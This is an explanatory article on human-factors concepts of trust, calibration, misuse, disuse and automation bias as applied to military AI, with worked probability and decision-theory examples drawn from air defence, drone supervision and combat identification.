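# Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse of automation as concepts for military AI

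## What do trust, reliance, misuse, disuse and abuse mean?

Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse are terms from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They describe how well a person's trust in an automated aid, and dependence on it, fit what the aid can do. An automated aid is any machine that gives a person a judgement, an alarm or a recommendation, or carries out part of the task. For example, software may label a new aircraft on an air-defence operator's screen as hostile. The operator has about a minute to accept the label and fire, or reject it and hold. Accepting a wrong label may kill a friendly crew, and rejecting a correct one may let a missile reach the people the battery protects.

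Researchers developed this vocabulary by studying factory controllers, ships and cockpits, mostly before 2005. Writers on military AI have since borrowed it, and some of the terms have changed meaning.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an automated aid or leaving a task to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

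The definition of trust needs both uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who could read the aircraft's markings through a telescope would not need to trust the label, and an operator in a classroom exercise with nothing at stake would hardly need to either.

Earlier authors used "trust" to mean different things. Some meant an expectation about how another party will behave, others a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to that party, and a few the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See organise these definitions with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

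In the air-defence case, the chain starts with the operator's beliefs, for example that the software got every label right in last month's exercise and that it listens for a radio signal sent by friendly aircraft. Trust belongs to the next stage, attitude, which is the operator's evaluation of those beliefs and is partly a feeling. Trust combines with other factors, such as the operator's confidence in their own reading of the screen, their workload and their sense of the risk, to form an intention, perhaps to accept the next label unless something looks odd. Whether the operator acts on that intention depends on circumstances, such as how much time remains and whether someone has configured the console properly.

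Trust, the intention to rely and reliance are separate steps, and they do not always occur together. Suppose the software mislabelled two airliners last week and the operator no longer trusts it. A new contact is forty seconds away, nobody answers the radio, and no other sensor covers that part of the sky. The operator relies on the software's label without trusting it, because there is no time to check and waiting looks worse. A second operator trusts the software completely and intends to switch it to automatic firing if several missiles arrive together. When they do, they land before the operator has finished changing the mode, so the operator never relies on the software despite trusting it and intending to use it. Lee and See describe this second pattern more generally: operators may trust automation and still lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than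 it saves.

An accident investigator who knows only that the operator followed the machine does not yet know whether the operator trusted it.

### The experiments behind the idea

Research on whether trust affects what operators do began with Muir's doctoral studies in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, according to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. Muir adopted a model of trust between close partners, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. In 1987 and 1994, Muir argued that trust in a machine grows through similar stages.

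Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), ran two experiments with a simulated industrial process. Operators rated their trust in the accuracy of a pump's responses, in its display, and in the pump overall. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even a fault that had no effect on overall system performance. Operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also checked trusted automation less often. Much of the harm from over-reliance arises this way, because an operator who has stopped checking will not see a failure.

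John Lee, Moray's doctoral student, continued the work with a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant that operators could control manually or automatically. Operators seldom changed their choice after things went wrong, and they were far less likely to leave manual control than automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992) found in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that when disturbances made the plant hard to run by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, even when continuing by hand ended in a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. When a fault made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. Effort cannot explain the difference, because manual commands took as many keystrokes as engaging the automation.

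According to Lee and See, one likely reason trust fails to recover fully when a machine improves is that operators can watch automation at work only while relying on it. An operator who has switched from an automatic pump controller to manual control gathers no more evidence about the controller, and so has little reason to revise a low opinion of it. Lee and See add that a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to engage the automation, and to trust it more as they watch it work, while another settles into doing everything by hand.

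Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, then measured how much of this behaviour trust could account for. Across four experiments, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill. A statistical model built from those two ratings and each person's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, and those with the opposite pattern leaned towards the automation. Trust alone would therefore have predicted use poorly, because two operators can trust a machine equally but use it differently if one of them thinks they can do better.

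Trust also moved gradually. The effect of a fault spread over several trials, and according to Lee and See a first-order differential equation can account for the change. In the simplest form of such an equation, *T* is the person's present trust, *C* is the level of trust that the machine's present performance would support, and τ is a time constant:

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

Trust changes faster when the gap between *T* and *C* is wider. When τ is large, the operator's trust lags far behind changes in the machine.

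The exact percentages may not carry over to a battery under attack, because trust by definition involves vulnerability and a simulated plant cannot hurt anyone. But trust does not seem to matter only in the laboratory. Lee and See cite field studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and process plants in which it also helped to explain what people did.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the information that supports trust under three bases: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does now and has done in the past, including how often its "hostile" label has been right on similar tasks. Process is how the aid works and whether its method suits the situation. An operator who knows that the software classifies aircraft by speed and height has grounds to doubt it when a damaged friendly jet comes in low and fast. Purpose is why the designers built the aid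 and whether the present use falls within what they intended. On this basis, operators have little reason to trust software meant for ballistic missiles when the targets are small drones. Purpose is harder to apply to machines because between people it corresponds to goodwill, which a pump controller does not have. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. Trust that draws on several bases tends to be more stable than trust that draws on only one, which can be volatile.

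The order in which people come to these bases of trust is much less certain than the bases themselves. Muir expected faith to come last, but in the experiments with Moray it came first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates on a simulated pasteuriser, and this time dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. The failure to replicate is a problem for any theory of fixed stages, but less of a problem for Lee and See's view that people build trust from whatever information they have. Operators who have read what a machine is for but have no experience of it can only base their initial trust on its purpose.

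### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Calibration is how closely trust matches the aid's capability, and so how well placed it is. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied the terms "use", "misuse" and "disuse" for the behaviour that follows from a good or bad match, and "abuse" for the conduct of people who decide what to automate.

Use is the neutral term for operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, for whatever reason. Lee and See describe a study of drivers with a navigation aid, in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a city they knew than among people in an unfamiliar one. This is roughly sensible use, since the first group had a better alternative in their own knowledge of the city.

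Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, in that people violate an assumption the automation depends on without knowing it. In debates about AI policy, by contrast, "misuse" usually means deliberately using a system for harmful ends.

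A missed failure does not prove misuse, however. A 1993 experiment found that people missed many faults in a highly reliable automated system, and the researchers attributed this to complacency. According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Moray later reanalysed the results and concluded that the operators had probably checked the system about as often as was optimal. Even optimal checking misses some faults, so identifying over-reliance requires a standard for the right amount of reliance.

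Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. Lee and See give the example of paper mills that Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Computers had changed the work of another of Zuboff's operators, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy away from them.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that many of them occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real faults and sounds in 1% of checks where there is no fault. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, then in a million checks the alarm will sound about 99 times for a real fault and about 10,000 times when there is none. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will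 also ignore the 99 real warnings.

Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. The Washington Metrorail collision of January 1996 fits this definition well. According to *Safety Recommendation*, the Safety Board's letter to the transit authority, a train failed to stop at Shady Grove, the last station on its line, ran about 470 feet past the platform into the rail yard and struck a parked train. Its operator died. The Board's *Railroad Accident Report* lists several safety issues, including management's decision to end routine manual operation of trains, how managers communicated and how the system controlled train speed. The decision to end manual operation shows why abuse needs its own term, because operators cannot choose to over-rely or under-rely on automation when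 managers have already made the choice. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Some newer texts use the term "automation bias" where older ones would have used "misuse". The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s to mean using an aid's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing information oneself. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, as when air-defence software flags nothing and the operator never looks at the radar picture. It can also lead to errors of commission, as when the operator fires on an aircraft labelled "hostile" although the screen shows it climbing away.

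Policy writers often treat automation bias as another name for misuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for instance, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The two overlap heavily, but either can occur without the other. Misuse can occur without automation bias when, for example, instructors tell an operator that the software is right 99% of the time but the true figure is 80%. The operator may weigh all the evidence carefully and still follow the software's labels too often, and the remedy is to give them the correct figure. Conversely, an operator who never checks an aid has automation bias, but relies on the aid about as much as they should if it outperforms any check they could make in the time available.

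Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Part of the explanation seems to be that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than their own. Human-factors researchers had observed something similar before the term existed. In work that Lee and See review, people who expected an aid to be perfect tended to abandon it once they saw it err, and people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one.

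Aversion is therefore one cause of disuse, but others involve no dislike of machines. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes failing to recognise that both an automated and a manual option are available, and misjudging how useful each would be. For example, an operator can disuse a console's automatic mode because they do not know it exists.

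## What makes trust calibrated, and how do resolution and specificity differ from it?

Judging whether an operator is misusing or disusing an aid requires some standard for how much trust the aid deserves. Lee and See show that standard in a diagram. The horizontal axis is the aid's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, and the vertical axis is the person's trust. Trust is calibrated along a diagonal line, where it matches capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

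"Distrust" is a slightly misleading label because it covers anyone who trusts an aid less than its performance warrants. An operator who thinks an aid is right 90% of the time, when it is right 99% of the time, counts as distrusting it despite thinking well of it, whereas an operator who expects nothing from a useless aid is calibrated.

The diagram also shows resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. Each point can represent a different aid, or the same aid in a different condition. If trust rises in step with capability, the points run along the diagonal and resolution is good. If capability varies widely but trust stays about the same, the points lie on a nearly flat line and resolution is poor. Lee and See credit the term "resolution" to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), and "calibration" to Muir and to Lee and Moray.

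People seem to differ a good deal in resolution. In studies that Lee and See cite, trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some people and relatively little for others. A general tendency to trust does not seem to cause poor resolution. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a machine can do.

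Resolution may also be uneven for a single person. Trust falls as reliability falls, and some evidence suggests that it drops much faster below a certain level of reliability. Estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting. Someone whose trust drops this way would distinguish sharply between an aid above that level and one below it, but hardly at all between two aids on the same side.

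### Trust as a probability

To place a person on the diagram, a researcher needs trust and capability on the same scale, but they are usually measured on different ones. Capability might be the share of labels an aid gets right, while trust is typically a rating on a questionnaire. Nobody can tell whether a trust rating of 70 out of 100 is too high for an aid that is right 83% of the time, because the rating is not an estimate of how often the aid is right. Ratings can still show whether trust rises when an aid improves, but they are much weaker evidence of overtrust.

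Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's model removes the mismatch by treating trust as the person's perceived probability that the aid is right in a given situation. An operator who trusts a label at 83% expects such labels to be correct 83 times in 100 in similar situations. The operator overtrusts the aid if this probability is higher than the real success rate and distrusts it if the probability is lower. Because the probability is tied to a situation, it can also depend on whatever the operator can see at the time, such as the weather or the distance to the target.

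Treating trust as a perceived probability leaves out its emotional side. In Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour, a perceived probability is a belief, and trust is the partly emotional evaluation of such beliefs. They accept that analytic approaches help determine how much trust is appropriate, but think these approaches probably overstate people's capacity for calculation and understate the role of feeling. Two operators who both expect an aid to be right 83% of the time could feel quite differently about depending on it. Perceived probability is therefore better as a standard for judging trust than as an account of how people come to have it.

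### Three operators and one classifier

Suppose that software labels vehicles in drone images as military or civilian. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in snow. Snow appears in 30% of the images, so its overall success rate is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.83

Operator A trusts every label at 83%. Operator B has noticed that the labels are less reliable in snow, and trusts them at 86% in clear weather and 76% in snow. Operator C trusts them at 95% in clear weather and 55% in snow. B's average trust is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.83, and C's is also 0.83, so all three are calibrated on average. If a researcher asked each of them how often the software is right, all three would give the same correct answer, even though they should behave very differently in a snowstorm.

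The three operators share one point on Lee and See's diagonal when plotted by overall success rate. When they are plotted separately for each kind of weather, only C stays on the diagonal. B falls somewhat below it in clear weather and well above it in snow, and A is further from it than B in both. Whether an operator counts as calibrated can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides the conditions.

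The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, separates the three. It is the average, over all the images, of the squared difference between the operator's probability that the label is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

For a group of images in which the software is right with probability *p* and the operator's trust is *q*, the expected score is

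p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the software's errors, and the operator cannot change it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for trusting too much or too little. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they do not believe.

Operator C has no penalty in clear weather or snow. C's score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in clear weather and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 in snow, which gives 0.108 when weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. B's penalties of 0.09² in clear weather and 0.21² in snow raise the overall score to 0.126. A's penalties of 0.12² and 0.28² raise it to 0.141. Even C's score is well above zero, because C knows that nearly half the labels in snow are wrong but not which ones.

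### Splitting the score

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score divides into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the images into groups according to the probability the operator gave.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the operator gave a group and the share of labels in that group that were right.
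- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. It is large when the operator has separated images on which the software does well from images on which it does badly.
- Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411. It is irreducible in that it depends on the software and the mix of images, and no operator can alter it. Good resolution can only offset it.

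| Operator | Trust in clear weather | Trust in snow | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0.1411 | 0.1411 |
| B | 86% | 76% | 0.0189 | 0.0336 | 0.1411 | 0.1264 |
| C | 95% | 55% | 0 | 0.0336 | 0.1411 | 0.1075 |

By this measure, A is perfectly calibrated, because A says 83% about every label and the software is right 83% of the time. But A's estimates don't help anyone decide which labels to double-check. B's average is also correct, but B has some calibration error. B says 86% in clear weather, where the software is right more often than that, and 76% in snow, where it is right much less often. B still beats A by a fair margin.

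Forecasters define resolution differently from Lee and See. By the forecasters' definition, B and C have the same resolution because both sort the images into the same two groups, and the numbers they attach to the groups do not affect it. By Lee and See's definition, B's resolution is poor because a 40-point difference in capability produces only a 10-point difference in trust. In Murphy's split, that same fault is calibration error.

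An operator who has the effect of weather backwards might trust labels at 55% when it is clear and 95% when it snows. The operator's resolution is still 0.0336, because the groups are the same, but the Brier score is 0.2675, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% about every image.

A and B need to learn different things in training. B already knows which images are difficult, so a card listing the software's success rate in each kind of weather would bring B's trust in line with C's. A needs to learn that snow affects the success rate. Telling A only the overall rate would not help, because A already knows it.

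A's calibration is also fragile. Suppose the unit moves north for the winter and snow now appears in 80% of the images. The software has not changed, but its overall success rate falls to 63%. A still trusts it at 83%, which is now 20 points too high. A's score rises to 0.273, so A would do better to say 50% every time. B's score rises to 0.244 and C's to 0.208, but C's trust is still exactly right in both kinds of weather. The harm from A's error depends on the consequences of a wrong label, and A can notice the error only by seeing labels turn out wrong.

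### Trust that follows the situation

Lee and See distinguish two kinds of specificity. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in a system's capability from moment to moment and situation to situation. When it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions, components or modes of a system rather than to the whole system.

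Trust can have specificity without good resolution, and the reverse is also possible. B's trust has temporal specificity because it falls as soon as snow appears, but its resolution is poor because it falls by too little. Another operator might correctly trust three classifiers at 95%, 80% and 60% overall, yet never adjust for the weather. This operator's trust has good resolution between systems but no temporal specificity.

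Lee and See link temporal specificity to the time constant in the equation for how trust changes. If the weather changes daily, an operator who learns only from the software's mistakes, and whose trust takes weeks to change, will end up like A, with trust near 83% in all weather. An operator who learns faster will still lag, trusting the software too much when the snow begins and too little after it clears. Lee and See expect this lag to make reliance unstable.

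Telling operators beforehand about the conditions in which automation is less reliable should avoid the lag. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this with air traffic controllers, who used an automated tool to help detect aircraft on conflicting paths in a real-time simulation. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Masalonis told one group about this weakness before the experiment, and that group trusted the tool less in the scenarios where it was weaker.

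The trained controllers' overall performance was no better. They reported more conflicts, both real and false, so they had become readier to raise an alarm but no better at telling real conflicts from false ones. In general they were also more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do. Trust was related to unquestioning acceptance only among the untrained controllers. A few words of training had made trust more specific, but it is much less clear that this made reliance more specific.

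Without such a warning, people may not notice a change in reliability, or may not report it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed online participants pictures of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which color had more. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

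Among the 80 people analyzed, trust did not differ between the groups and did not change significantly over the blocks. People gave about the same trust ratings to an aid that had become perfect as to one that had become useless. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues that used the same range of reliability, trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving.

Participants' behaviour did follow the aid's reliability to some extent. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it conflicted with their own first answer. This share rose slightly in the group with the improving aid and fell slightly in the other group. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant alone. Participants' accuracy after the recommendation followed the aid's reliability much more clearly.

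Participants may have switched less often to a bad aid's answers because they paid attention to their own confidence, without forming any opinion of the aid. A perfect aid contradicts only wrong answers, which people were probably less sure of. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers, which people had better reason to keep. The difference in switching therefore doesn't necessarily show that people sensed the change without being able to report it. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge even their own performance, and suggest that providing it could help people calibrate.

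People who have worked with a machine for a long time may do better. *Understanding Is Key* is a study of railway signallers who use a system that sets train routes automatically. All agreed that the system performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but not so poor that they would switch it off entirely. Their overall trust was neutral. The study suggests that signallers may build up a set of situations in which they trust the system, and take manual control in the others. If so, the neutral average hides a pattern more like Operator C's. However, the questionnaire recorded only the signallers' opinions, so it cannot establish that they changed control at the right moments.

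Signallers can also see that a disruption has started, just as C can see snow. The same strategy would be difficult with an aid whose users can't see when conditions are bad for it, which is often the case with learned aids.

### Does one bad component lower trust in the rest?

The early process-control experiments suggested that trust has high functional specificity. In the simulated plants that Muir, Moray and Lee used, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and Moray also found in a later statistical analysis that trust was specific to individual controllers. However, Lee and See note that the degree of specificity depends on the information operators receive and on their goals in controlling the system.

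Later laboratory work pointed the other way. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009), participants used a perfectly reliable aid alongside an unreliable one. They tended to treat the two aids as a unit, which Keller and Rice called system-wide trust. The better strategy was component-specific trust, or judging each aid on its own record. Participants also had another task to do at the same time, which may have left them little attention for judging the aids separately. Other researchers have called the result the pull-down effect, because a poor component pulls down trust in good ones. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) found evidence for the effect in a more realistic setting, with people supervising several drones.

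None of this work had established what experienced military operators would do. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues studied this question with fighter pilots in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* In a press account, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Dolan (2024) reports that thirteen active and retired pilots with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario, a pilot supervised four drones, watched them for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included one unreliable drone, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

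The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did raise the pilots' workload. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported a lower workload. The researchers also gave some drones different types of names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart. This made no significant difference, which surprised Lyons.

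The small sample of thirteen pilots limits how much weight this result should carry against the earlier ones, because an effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need replication with other samples and in other domains. However, the study's participants and task are the ones that matter most for military use.

The researchers favour expertise as the explanation, but the task may also matter. The pilots had to watch individual drones for errors and then choose one for the strike, so they had a strong reason to judge each drone separately. This would fit Lee and See's point about operators' goals. An experiment that gave novices the pilots' task, or gave pilots a task that did not require telling the drones apart, would help separate the two explanations.

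There is also a question about whether pull-down is always a mistake. If one drone misidentifies a truck because its lens is cracked, the error has no bearing on the others. If all four drones run the same software, it might. Suppose an operator thinks that a shared software fault and a local fault are equally likely. A shared fault would mean that every drone is right only 60% of the time, and a local fault would leave the other three at 95%. The operator's trust in those three should immediately drop to

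0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

If the other drones then make five correct identifications in a row, the chance of a shared fault falls to about 9% and trust should return to about 92%. An operator can therefore reasonably trust the good drones less for a short time, but not after a long run of correct answers. In Keller and Rice's experiment the second aid was perfectly reliable, so lasting suspicion of it was an error. If four drones carried the snow-blind classifier, they would all get worse in the same storm, and an operator who saw one fail there would be right to trust the other three less.

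## When is it right to rely on an aid, and how can misuse and disuse be measured?

Even an operator who knows exactly how often an aid is right must compare that rate with their own accuracy to decide whether to rely on it. A vehicle label that is right 55% of the time in snow is worth following if the operator can only guess, but not if the operator can recognise 80% of the vehicles by eye. Relying on the aid when the operator would do better alone is misuse, and ignoring it when it would do better is disuse.

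In decision theory, it is right to rely on an aid when doing so gives a lower expected loss than using one's own judgement. Expected loss is the severity of each possible error multiplied by its probability, summed over all errors. Misuse is relying on the aid when this does not lower the expected loss, and disuse is not relying on it when this would. The comparison depends on how reliable the aid and the person are, how severe each kind of error is, and how common each kind of case is (the base rate).

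### "Friend" or "unknown"

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%, according to *Avoiding Fratricide*, a 1993 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Army then pursued devices for combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friend, enemy or neutral. With one of them, the Battlefield Combat Identification System, the gunner's device sent a millimetre-wave signal towards a vehicle, and any vehicle with the same equipment sent back a signal identifying it as a friend. Without a reply, the gunner had to treat the vehicle as "unknown" and follow the normal rules for opening fire.

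This design cannot distinguish a friend without the equipment from an enemy. *Minimizing Friendly Fire* (1993), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that the Army planned to buy 1,520 of the systems. It had sent over 2,300 Abrams tanks, 2,200 Bradley fighting vehicles and 20,000 Humvees to the Gulf. A later GAO report adds that question-and-answer systems identify only friends whose equipment is compatible and working. The Army ended the programme in 2001 to free money for newer forces, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2001).

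Suppose a gunner meets 1,000 vehicles, half of them friendly, and enemies never produce a "friend" reply. If 95% of friends answer the signal, 25 do not, so the gunner sees 525 unknowns, of which 4.8% are friends. If only 60% of friends answer, 200 do not, so the gunner sees 700 unknowns, of which 28.6% are friends.

### How sure does the gunner need to be?

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is an enemy. Let *F* be the cost of hitting a friend and *E* the cost of letting an enemy go. Firing is a mistake only if the vehicle is a friend, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire is a mistake only if the vehicle is an enemy, so its expected loss is *pE*. The gunner should fire when

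(1 − p)F < pE, which is the same as p > F / (F + E)

If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, the gunner should fire only when the target is more than 90% likely to be an enemy. Suppose there are equal numbers of friends and enemies. When 95% of friends answer, a target that does not answer is an enemy 95.2% of the time, so the gunner should fire. When 60% answer, it is an enemy 71.4% of the time, so the gunner should hold fire. The devices work the same way in both cases, but fewer friendly vehicles carry one in the second. The right response changes from firing to holding fire when the share of friends that answer falls below 88.9%.

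If letting an enemy go counts as a loss of one unit, never firing results in a loss of 500 units over the 1,000 vehicles. Firing at every unknown results in a loss of 225 units when 95% of friends answer and 1,800 when 60% do. A gunner who learned to fire at unknowns in a well-equipped brigade and kept doing so in a poorly equipped one would be misusing the device, while one who moved the other way and kept holding fire would be disusing it.

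The base rate also matters. Suppose 95% of friends answer but four in five vehicles are friendly, as they might be behind the front line. Of 1,000 vehicles, 40 friends fail to answer and 200 are enemies, so an unknown is an enemy 83.3% of the time. The gunner should now hold fire, even though the devices are as widespread and reliable as before.

The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration. If hitting a friend were twice as bad as letting an enemy escape, the threshold would be 66.7%, and the gunner should fire at unknowns even when 60% of friends answer. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, the rules of engagement depend partly on the same comparison between the consequences of taking a friend for an enemy and those of taking an enemy for a friend, so interceptor pilots follow different rules in different situations. The chapter notes that friendly fire damages morale and cohesion far more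 than a similar loss to the enemy, which is a reason to weight it heavily. But it also warns that very strict precautions can raise total casualties, because enemies who escape go on shooting. Commanders have to settle the ratio, and two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a gunner misused a device because they weigh the two errors differently.

The gunner can usually also look at the vehicle. Suppose the gunner correctly identifies 80% of enemies by sight and mistakes 20% of friends for enemies. If a vehicle looks like an enemy, the odds that it is one are then four times what they were before. Without the device, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, and the gunner should hold fire. When 60% of friends answer, a failure to answer alone gives odds of 5 to 2, or 71.4%, and the gunner should again hold fire. If the vehicle both looks like an enemy and fails to answer,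 the odds are 10 to 1, or 90.9%, and the gunner should fire.

In the well-equipped brigade, a gunner should hold fire on an unknown that looks like a friend, because its appearance lowers the odds that it is an enemy from 20 to 1 to 5 to 1, a probability of 83.3%. This calculation assumes that the device and the gunner fail independently. If dust blocked both the signal and the view, the combined evidence would be weaker than calculated. Still, the best way to use an aid is often to combine it with one's own judgement, and treating reliance as a choice between the two can be a mistake.

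### Alarms and silence

Many aids sound an alarm when they detect something and otherwise stay silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to such aids. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is not acting while there is no alarm. "Resting on the aid's silence" is a clearer name for the second response, since "reliance" also means acting on an aid in general. One Naval Research Laboratory paper swaps "compliance" and "reliance" in its introduction.

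An aid's alarms and its silence can deserve different levels of trust. In the earlier example, real faults are so rare that only about one alarm in 102 is genuine, but silence is wrong only about once in 990,000 checks. A well-calibrated operator would doubt nearly every alarm and rely on the silence. A single rating of trust in this aid would describe neither response.

Ignoring the alarm can also be correct. Suppose that investigating an alarm takes ten minutes and that an overlooked fault takes five hours to repair. Finding one real fault means investigating about 102 alarms, which takes 17 hours to save five hours of repairs. The operator should therefore ignore the alarm, and doing so is not disuse. If an overlooked fault takes 200 hours to repair, the operator should investigate every alarm. In general, an alarm is worth investigating when the probability that it is genuine exceeds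 the loss from investigating it divided by the loss from overlooking a fault. An inspector who saw a crew ignoring 99% of its alarms would need to know both losses to tell whether the crew was disusing the aid.

False alarms and misses damage trust differently, partly because people learn of them differently. An operator who investigates a false alarm finds nothing and knows at once that the aid was wrong. People notice a miss only if they happen to be looking or after the damage is done. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, so that operators respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. Misses, once known, should mainly make operators less willing to rely on the aid's silence, so that they spend time checking for themselves.

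Experiments only partly support this division. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied separately how often alarms were right and how often silence was right. People's compliance with alarms depended mainly on how often the alarms were right, but their reliance on silence depended on both. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had found a similar asymmetry in 2007. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while one prone to misses reduced only reliance on silence. Frequent false alarms may therefore lead operators to keep checking even when the aid's silence is reliable, which is a form of disuse.

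Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, found that two kinds of false alarm affected drivers' trust and compliance differently in a simulator. Some alarms were random and drivers could not interpret them, while others followed the system's rules but seemed unnecessary to the driver. This makes sense if drivers use alarms to judge how the system works, since an unnecessary alarm at least shows that the system detected the car ahead.

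People also comply with alarms they should ignore. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an earlier experiment by Meyer, students looked for a signal on a screen with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how informative the indicator was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout. These were hardest to ignore when the warning was built into the display the students were judging.

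However, failing to adjust is not always an error. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), 60 undergraduates did a simulated mining task. They earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box, and could switch to a hidden window to check whether a cart was full. Pressing a key earned them 100 minerals if the cart was full and lost them 50 if it was not. A tone signalled a full cart. The four versions of the tone were about equally good at telling full carts from others, but they differed in how often they sounded. At one extreme, the tone detected 91% of full carts with 15% false alarms, and at the other it detected 67% with 3% false alarms.

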